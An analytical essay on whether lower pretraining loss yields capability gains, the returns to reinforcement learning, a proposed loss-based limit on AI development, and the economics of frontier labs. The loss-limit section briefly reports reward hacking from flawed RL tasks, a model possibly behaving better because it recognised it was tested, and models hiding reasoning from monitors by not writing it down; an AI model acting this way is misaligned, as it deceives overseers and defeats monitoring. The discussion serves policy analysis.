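On Epoch AI's index, o1 scores 14 points higher than GPT-4o. The gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o was only 10 points, although it took more than two years and loss fell by 0.082 nats. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the score rose by 26 points while loss fell by only 0.025 nats.

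The reference page *Epoch AI* says the two indexes are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's index relies mostly on internal benchmarks and few results link it to the public one. Still, the two indexes' scores differ by at most 2.2 points on the four models that have both, so the gap between GPT-4o and o1 does not depend on Anthropic's private tests.

The same is true of Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's code, but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5 respectively. The largest gain came with 3.7, the company's first reasoning model. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss puts a lower limit on a model's capability but no upper limit.

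### GPT-4.5

OpenAI tried to make GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, more capable mainly by using a larger base model. GPT-4.5 did not reason before it answered. Its loss was 0.028 nats below GPT-4o's, and it scored 7 points higher than the latest version of GPT-4o.

Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which also answers without reasoning first. GPT-4.1's loss was almost as high as GPT-4o's, yet it matched GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $2 and $8 for GPT-4.1. It withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service in July 2025 and recommended GPT-4.1 as the replacement.

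Both scores have an uncertainty range of about 131 to 139, so GPT-4.5 could have been somewhat better. It may also have had strengths that benchmarks miss, such as the nuance Lambert noticed in larger models. But a loss 0.026 nats lower gave it no measurable lead over a far cheaper model. GPT-5.2 later scored 15 points higher than GPT-4.5 despite having a slightly higher loss.

OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's effective compute, the corrected Chinchilla exponent and the fall in loss from 0.913 to 0.876 would imply a floor of 0.80 nats on OpenAI's code. GPT-6.2 Astra has already reached 0.761, so either the gain in effective compute was smaller than tenfold, or loss on this code falls more slowly with compute than loss on web text does.

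### A regression on 19 open models

Hand-picked pairs can exaggerate how loosely loss and ability are connected. Ivanov took all the open-weight reasoning models that had an ECI score and an available base model, apart from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for his machine. That left 19 models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted

ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

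where c is the number of points that models gain each year at the same loss. It came out at 6.9, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52 per cent as fast (35 to 75 per cent).

The formula accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores. Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and miscellaneous writing, all from after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and the choice of text hardly changed the result. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's loss figures are misleading simply because the company measures loss on code. Ivanov gives no value for b, so readers can't calculate from the post how many points correspond to a given drop in loss.

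He is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. Restricting the sample to one laboratory changed the estimate more than other checks did. The 52 per cent figure also compares different groups, because the 6.9 points are for all 19 models and the 13.3 points are for only the leaders.

A small model distilled from another developer's larger model learns from that model's outputs, so it can improve at a fixed loss when the larger model gets better. Some of the 6.9 points may therefore come indirectly from lower loss in larger models.

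### How many points a nat is worth

OpenAI's scores rose quickly both when its models' loss was almost flat and when it was falling. Between GPT-4o and o3, Anthropic's index rose by 22 points in 11 months while loss fell by 0.002 nats. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the index rose by 27.4 points in 19 months while loss fell by 0.141 nats. The index rose by 11,000 points per nat in the first period and 194 in the second. Neither ratio measures the value of lower loss, because reinforcement learning, data and inference compute also changed.

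Ivanov's result allows a rough correction. If OpenAI's models would have gained 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, that accounts for 11 of the 27.4 points gained since o3. The other 16.5 points come to about 1.2 points for each 0.01 nats, or 0.9 to 1.4 across Ivanov's interval. This estimate uses a rate from open models and assumes that the two sources of progress are additive. The spacing of the index also depends on modelling assumptions, so a gain of 1.2 points might mean much more on one part of the scale than on another. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares this problem to the one with IQ points.

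In 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models fell about seven times faster than before, but their capability scores rose only 1.6 to 2.8 times as fast as before. GPT-6.2 Astra scores roughly 22 to 24 points above GPT-5.2, after adjusting for the difference between the two indexes. That is a gain of 24 to 27 points a year, compared with 9.5 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, or 15 a year from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2.

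An earlier acceleration had little to do with loss. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. In late 2026, nostalgebraist argued on LessWrong (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*) that only OpenAI had sped up then, and that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed only in late 2025. On this view, each company sped up once, perhaps because it had begun large-scale reinforcement learning.

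The loss curves support this explanation for OpenAI, whose models' loss barely changed in 2024. They support it less clearly for Anthropic, whose models' loss fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026. Better pretraining could have contributed to Anthropic's acceleration, and so could the coding agents that other commentators credit.

### Why reinforcement learning needs a good base model

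Later stages of training depend on earlier ones. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so the model has to succeed occasionally before it can improve this way. For example, a developer might let a model make 64 attempts at each problem.

| Chance that one attempt is correct | Chance of at least one correct attempt in 64 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 10% | 99.9% |

When the model's success rate is 0.1 per cent per attempt, it learns nothing from most problems because all its attempts fail. At 1 per cent, nearly half the problems produce a successful attempt to reinforce.

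A very small fall in average loss can produce that difference, since a 10,000-token solution becomes ten times as likely when its average loss falls by 0.00023 nats per token. This is another way Lambert's argument could work. The better base model only needs to succeed occasionally on the hard step, because reinforcement learning can turn an occasional success into a frequent one. As before, the improvement has to occur on the tokens that decide the answer.

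The developer could instead make 640 attempts with the old model, and at least one would also be correct for 47 per cent of the problems. A smaller model uses less compute for each attempt. Patel and Han write that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times as much text, relative to their size, as the Chinchilla law recommends. This reduces the inference compute needed for reinforcement learning and for serving customers.

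With a budget of 10^26 FLOP, a developer could train a model a tenth of the recommended size on ten times the recommended amount of text, if that much text existed. The corrected Chinchilla fit predicts that the model's loss would be 0.022 nats above the lowest achievable with that budget, a loss the developer could have reached with a fifth of the compute. But generating each token would take about a tenth as much compute as with the recommended model. Developers may therefore accept a higher loss on purpose to get this saving, which a table of losses does not show.

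### Ord on the returns to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning provides little information per unit of compute. In pretraining, every token comes with the right answer, whereas in reinforcement learning a model may generate thousands of tokens of reasoning and receive only one signal, right or wrong. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

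Ord compares the two charts OpenAI released with o1. On AIME, a mathematics competition, using 100 times as much inference compute raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 per cent. Using 100 times as much reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. Each tenfold increase in inference compute therefore multiplied the odds (correct answers divided by wrong ones) by four, while each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute doubled them. A later chart covering o1 and o3 shows accuracy rising from 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement-learning compute, so the odds again roughly doubled with each tenfold increase.

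To compare these returns with pretraining, Ord uses two outside estimates that increasing training compute 100-fold helps about as much as increasing inference compute 1,000-fold. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, so its compute would have to increase a millionfold to match a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute.

Reinforcement learning was nevertheless very cost-effective at first, because developers started with so little of it. Each row of the table has ten times the reinforcement learning of the row above, so each step roughly doubles the odds.

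| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 9% |
| 100% | 2 | 82% |
| 1,000% | 11 | 450% |

A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025. At that point, improving a model by lowering its loss takes much less compute than improving it through reinforcement learning. By Ord's ratios, a developer who uses equal compute for both stages could get the same gain from ten times the pretraining or a thousand times the reinforcement learning. The first would multiply total training compute by 5.5 and the second by 500.

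Ord concluded in October 2025 that reinforcement learning was close to its limit and that pretraining had stalled, which left inference compute as the main way to use more hardware. The stall has since ended, at least at OpenAI. Judging by Ord's own ratios, a return to pretraining makes sense, although gw's account of delayed projects is enough to explain OpenAI's timing.

His ratios are rough because they come largely from one kind of mathematics test and from charts on which OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis. They also cover only the effect of adding compute to a similar training recipe, whereas developers keep improving their base models, training tasks and methods.

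Anthropic's progress suggests that those improvements matter a great deal. Its models' scores rose 39 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5.2, nearly twice the 21-point gain from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to GPT-4. Yet most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train. If Ord's ratios are approximately right, extra reinforcement-learning compute alone could not have produced such a gain within those compute limits.

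Inference compute is also a disputed explanation for recent progress. Ord found that the first reasoning models improved mostly by reasoning for much longer, about 30 times as long in one example, which a developer pays for on every answer. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes a different view of later gains. A reader of the article proposed checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the models' time horizon. If it does, longer tasks are becoming more expensive relative to their length, and developers could not keep this up indefinitely.

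### Loss as a limit on development

Pachocki wants laboratories to agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and not to cross a limit until they can monitor and understand their models well enough. "We must establish a stopping point," he said in an interview quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Greg Brockman back the idea and call perplexity their closest approximation to a model's IQ. But Constantin points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they have not proposed a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules.

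The case for using loss is reasonable. Loss stays useful for longer than benchmarks do, summarises broad ability in one number, and may indicate that a model has abilities nobody has tested for. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which matters if that stage carries its own risks.

Kaplan supports shared measures but has three objections to a limit on loss. To illustrate the first, he said it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3 (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). A limit that blocked models with a loss below 0.89 nats would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5, which has a loss of 0.893 and scores 13 points higher.

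His second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no cost. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or use a training objective other than predicting the next token. Customers wouldn't complain, because they don't pay for low loss. To make a finished model score badly on capability tests, developers would have to either make the product worse or deliberately deceive people.

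Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable. A subtler trick would be to multiply every probability by 0.97 and spread the remaining 3 per cent evenly over all tokens. This would raise the loss by up to 0.03 nats, more than OpenAI's whole improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, without changing which token is most likely. An evaluator with access to the model could detect and undo such a simple adjustment, but a choice made during training would be harder to detect.

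Kaplan's third objection is that the limit could make AI less safe, because laboratories would train smaller base models with more reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and a flaw in how one of them is scored can train a model to maximise the score instead of achieving the intended goal. 机器之心 reports audit results for four Claude models that went through the same round of post-training. The score for misaligned behaviour (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

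This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly concedes. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it was being observed. The comparison also varies the base model rather than the amount of reinforcement learning, which a limit on loss would increase.

Two of the objections depend on how well reinforcement learning can replace pretraining. The step from GPT-4o to o3 shows that it could replace pretraining when developers had barely begun to use it. If returns are now as poor as Ord estimates, a cap on loss would slow progress more than that step suggests, because reinforcement learning would be so expensive. Ivanov's estimate falls in between, and if it applies to the leading laboratories, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. But his models come from a period without a cap. Under a cap, developers would move staff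 and compute into post-training, which could speed up progress there, while small models would lose the benefit of learning from ever better large ones.

OpenAI is mainly concerned about monitoring, for which loss may be more informative than a general capability score. Models with lower loss can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan acknowledges this risk and accepts that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning better than earlier models could. He replies that the models used as monitors will improve too. That should help them judge suspicious actions, but they still won't be able to read reasoning that a model never wrote down.

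Training compute would be a worse basis for a limit. Two laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which most of this year's Claude models did not reach. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that threshold in a single run. Since June, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower it to 10^25.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A low loss is a good reason for caution, but this design is better than a limit on loss alone because o1 and o3 show that a high loss is weak evidence that a model is safe.

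Any such scheme also needs outsiders to take the measurements. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays on the subject mention no outside checks, although 机器之心 reports that both companies have agreed to host independent evaluators. Under a limit, a developer would benefit from a higher measured loss, and could raise it by, for example, leaving out training text that resembles the test. Evaluators could counter this by testing on fresh text of several kinds. Ivanov found that losses on web text, code and other writing rise and fall closely together, so a model that did unusually badly on only one of them would warrant further testing.

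## When a costly small gain is worth buying

A developer can profit from a small, expensive gain in quality if customers will pay much more for the better model. In an essay for Forethought, Ord uses this possibility to explain why companies are eager to buy more compute despite its poor technical returns. If revenue rises steeply enough with quality, each extra dollar spent can earn more than the last, which would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. Profit from one model could also pay for training the next, until power, chips or training text ran out.

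Suppose revenue is proportional to 1/x^v, where x is the reducible loss. Under the scaling law, x is proportional to compute to the power −0.178, so revenue grows at least as fast as compute only if v is at least 5.6. Halving the reducible loss takes 49 times as much compute, so it would have to multiply revenue by at least 49 as well.

OpenAI has published charts in which its compute and revenue both triple every year, and argues that stronger models bring in the revenue that buys more compute. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord is sceptical because revenue also depends on competition, prices and the supply of new customers, so it would be a coincidence if it rose exactly in proportion to compute. He thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford.

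### A break-even model for one more tenfold run

A single training run can pay off under a much weaker condition. The extra revenue it brings has to cover its cost before rivals match the model:

extra revenue needed per year = C/(m × T)

C is the extra cost of the run, m is the share of each extra dollar of revenue left after the costs of serving and selling, and T is the number of years before rivals catch up. Extra revenue is measured against what the company would have earned without the run, which could be less than it earns now if customers would otherwise leave.

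Anthropic's accounts give a rough value for m. Sacra puts the company's third-quarter revenue at 1.72 times its compute and infrastructure expenses, so these took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue. Some of that went on research, so m = 0.5 is a fairly cautious guess. For T, Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), writes that developers recoup much of a frontier model's cost in the first few months after release. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that cheaper open-weight models often match expensive ones in less than a year.

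The table applies these values to the training prices worked out earlier and compares the result with Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue of $17.0 billion (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

| Increase in training compute (FLOP) | Drop in loss (nats) | Extra cost | Extra revenue needed | As a share of six months' revenue | As a share of a year's revenue |
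|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 to 10^27 | 0.021 | $610 million | $1.2 billion | 4% | 2% |
| 10^27 to 10^28 | 0.014 | $6.1 billion | $12 billion | 36% | 18% |
| 10^28 to 10^29 | 0.009 | $61 billion | $122 billion | 359% | 179% |

The largest runs today cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the next tenfold increase falls between the first two rows. Anthropic could recover the cost of the second step in six months if the better model raised its revenue by about a third. To recover the cost of the third step in the same time, its revenue would have to more than quadruple.

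A run costs the same however many customers the developer has, so a company can afford to pay for smaller gains as its revenue grows. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. At that level, even the first step would have cost 53 per cent of six months' revenue.

Experiments and staff would raise these figures. If they tripled the cost of the second step, revenue would have to roughly double for six months. Breaking even is also a weak test, because the developer might earn more by spending the same money on post-training.

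### Where value rises steeply

Some tasks are worth paying for only if the model finishes them. Suppose a customer gains $1,000 from a finished task and nothing from a failed one, and checking each attempt costs $500. A model that succeeds half the time only breaks even. At 55 per cent it is worth an average of $50 an attempt, and at 60 per cent $100, so the second five-point gain doubles its value. Going from 90 to 95 per cent also adds $50, but this raises the model's value by only an eighth.

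Coding models seem to have crossed such a threshold for business customers. A panellist at the Milken Institute (2026) said that companies began adopting AI in earnest in October 2025, when coding models became good enough, and called it "almost like one moment in time". The loss of Anthropic's models fell by only 0.029 nats between February 2025 and April 2026. Either this small drop in loss was worth a great deal, or post-training produced most of the improvement.

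Longer tasks are also worth more, though perhaps only in proportion to their length. A participant in Ord's discussion points out that if a worker's hourly wage is constant, a task twice as long is worth twice as much. If errors follow reducible loss, as assumed earlier, ten times the compute allows tasks 1.5 times as long. If revenue rose by the same 50 per cent, it would pay for the second step in the table within six months, but not for the third. Scaling can therefore be profitable for a while despite poor technical returns, even without a steep rise in value.

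Competition makes small leads more valuable. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a tiny lead can win the whole reward when all of it goes to the best model. Programmers in particular tend to choose the best tool. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* cites an informal survey in which fewer than 1 per cent of respondents preferred Google's Gemini for coding, and reports that several Google DeepMind engineers threatened to leave if they had to stop using Claude.

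Revenue won this way comes partly from rivals, so the developer can gain far more than its customers do. The developer can also lose that gain as soon as a rival responds. Each company may therefore have good reason to pay for the next drop in loss even if the industry earns little from it.

The third source of steep value is AI research itself. Ord suggests that models might become good enough to find better algorithms on their own, which would make an expensive training run worthwhile even if customers paid little for the result. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that automating AI research is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

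Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated in spring 2026 that AI made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, as Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Todd calculates that this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs compute. METR gave a much higher estimate in November, when it found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of help from AI.

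In the break-even model, faster research lengthens T. At 1.2 times the speed, a developer does a year's work in ten months. If this speedup extended its lead from six months to eight, the extra revenue it needs per year to break even would fall by a quarter. But rivals whose own models speed up their research equally would catch up just as soon as before.

### Whether small developers catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that diminishing returns will eventually bring small developers close to the leaders. It compares a hypothetical small developer that always spends $1,000 on a training run with a leader that starts at $1,000 and increases its spending 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so even the small developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year. The table shows values calculated from the paper's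 formula, which uses a Chinchilla law with an exponent of 0.155.

| Years since the start | Leader's spending per run | Small developer's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 | 1.8 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 7 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.036 | 0.002 | 0.034 | 19 |

The difference peaks after a little over three years, then shrinks because the leader has hardly any reducible loss left to remove. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that money may not protect a company from competition in the long run.

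A year later, a team that included all three of them replied. In that paper, Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap between the two developers closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as the success rate on a fixed test. On a measure with no upper limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Time horizons grow much faster than that, so the gap in time horizons does not close.

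The table's last column shows how the two results fit together. If errors follow reducible loss, the leader's model can finish tasks seven times as long as the small developer's model can after ten years, and 19 times as long after 15. A programmer who checks the code every few hours would gradually stop noticing a difference between the two models, while one who wants to hand over the longest possible project would see the leader pull further ahead. Similarly, a cheap phone can now beat any human at chess, so someone who only wants to beat people has no use for the stronger engines that exist.

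The original paper allows for similar exceptions, including small differences in loss that fall on a few important tokens. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data could also teach models skills that human text doesn't contain.

Evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best model priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens was closing the gap with the best model overall on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When they fixed the number of parameters instead of the price, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow. MMLU-Pro has a maximum score, so it can't show whether a gap remains on longer or harder work.

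Long-run convergence is also little help in estimating T. In the table's model, the small developer reaches the leader's third-year loss nearly three years after the leader does, and the leader's tenth-year loss more than nine years after. The open models that follow the leaders within a year come from developers with much larger budgets, some of whom also learn from the leaders' outputs. These well-funded rivals matter far more for the next training run than a developer with $1,000 does.

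### Running costs and gains that users miss

A tenfold increase in training compute produces a model about three times as large, which costs about three times as much to run. In 2025, serving customers took about 40 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending. If that share still holds, serving costs about $7.9 billion over six months at the third-quarter rate. Moving every customer to a model three times as large would add $15.8 billion, more than twice the extra training cost of the 10^28 run.

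A developer can avoid much of this by charging more for the larger model, or by using it to train smaller ones. Todd reports that Claude Mythos cost about five times as much as its predecessor. At such a price, customers will use the larger model only for tasks where the improvement is worth paying for.

For many tasks, a small reduction in loss isn't worth a high cost. In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel asks whether someone who wants a taco recipe needs a model that can settle open mathematical conjectures. He also mentions reports that recent open-weight models are already useful as coding agents.

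Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer, who knows both models' probabilities, would need to tell which model predicts better. For a 5 per cent chance of error, the number of tokens needed is 2.65 divided by the difference in loss in nats, so a difference of 0.01 nats takes 265 tokens, about a page of text. Real users don't see the probabilities, and they judge answers rather than predictions, so they may never notice a difference that the ideal observer could detect easily.

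Companies can also fail to turn a better model into savings. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40 per cent of which reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10 per cent. Finance departments look at cost savings when they review AI bills, although savings leave out better products and faster work.

### Revenue, investment and the autumn fall in shares

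Revenue at the leading companies has beaten most forecasts. Anthropic had reportedly projected revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter of 2026, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, but it made $11.6 billion and $974 million. By summer, the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI was running at about $100 billion a year, by SemiAnalysis's estimate. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

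Anthropic's revenue has also grown faster than its compute costs. Parekh calculates that the company spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in early 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The figure rose to 58 cents in the third quarter, when the company made an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic blamed $5 billion of expensive short-term compute.

Revenue growth slowed to 47 per cent in the same quarter, after revenue had more than doubled in the quarter before. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had become less attractive relative to OpenAI's, and mentions GPT-6 Astra, which has a much lower loss than OpenAI's earlier models. But GPT-6 Astra came out only in September, so it can explain little of what happened in July and August. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, suggests that demand for Claude Code and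 Anthropic's other products may be nearing saturation.

Anthropic's commitments leave little room for that. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) counts $630 billion of compute contracts, 70 per cent of which the company can't cancel. About $448 billion of its wider planned spending falls due before the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year. If nearly all of that is compute, and compute again costs 48 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic will need about $220 billion of revenue a year, more than three times its third-quarter rate.

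Investment across the industry is further ahead of revenue. The largest cloud companies are spending nearly $700 billion on AI this year, while *The State of the AI Economy*, a study by Exponential View, forecasts that generative AI will earn $175 billion. The comparison somewhat overstates the problem, since data centres last for years and the companies also use them for their own products.

Investors became more worried in the autumn. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell by 5.5 per cent on 5 November. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributes the fall to doubts about financing, doubts about the returns on AI spending, and fear that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

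Neither the revenue nor the share prices measure the return on lower loss. The November sell-off came more than two weeks before OpenAI published its loss figures, and investors were judging the whole business, including interest rates on its debt and the politics of building permits.

OpenAI's history is more informative. Its revenue roughly tripled each year while its models' loss fell by only 0.025 nats from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so most of that growth must have come from other things, such as reasoning, better products and new users. It is too early to tell whether a large drop in loss leads to a jump in revenue. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $40 billion in August, just before the two releases with the largest drops.

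Even a jump in OpenAI's revenue after those releases could have several causes. A developer could isolate the effect of lower loss by giving two base models with different losses the same post-training, offering each to a random group of customers at the same price, and comparing how much the two groups spend.
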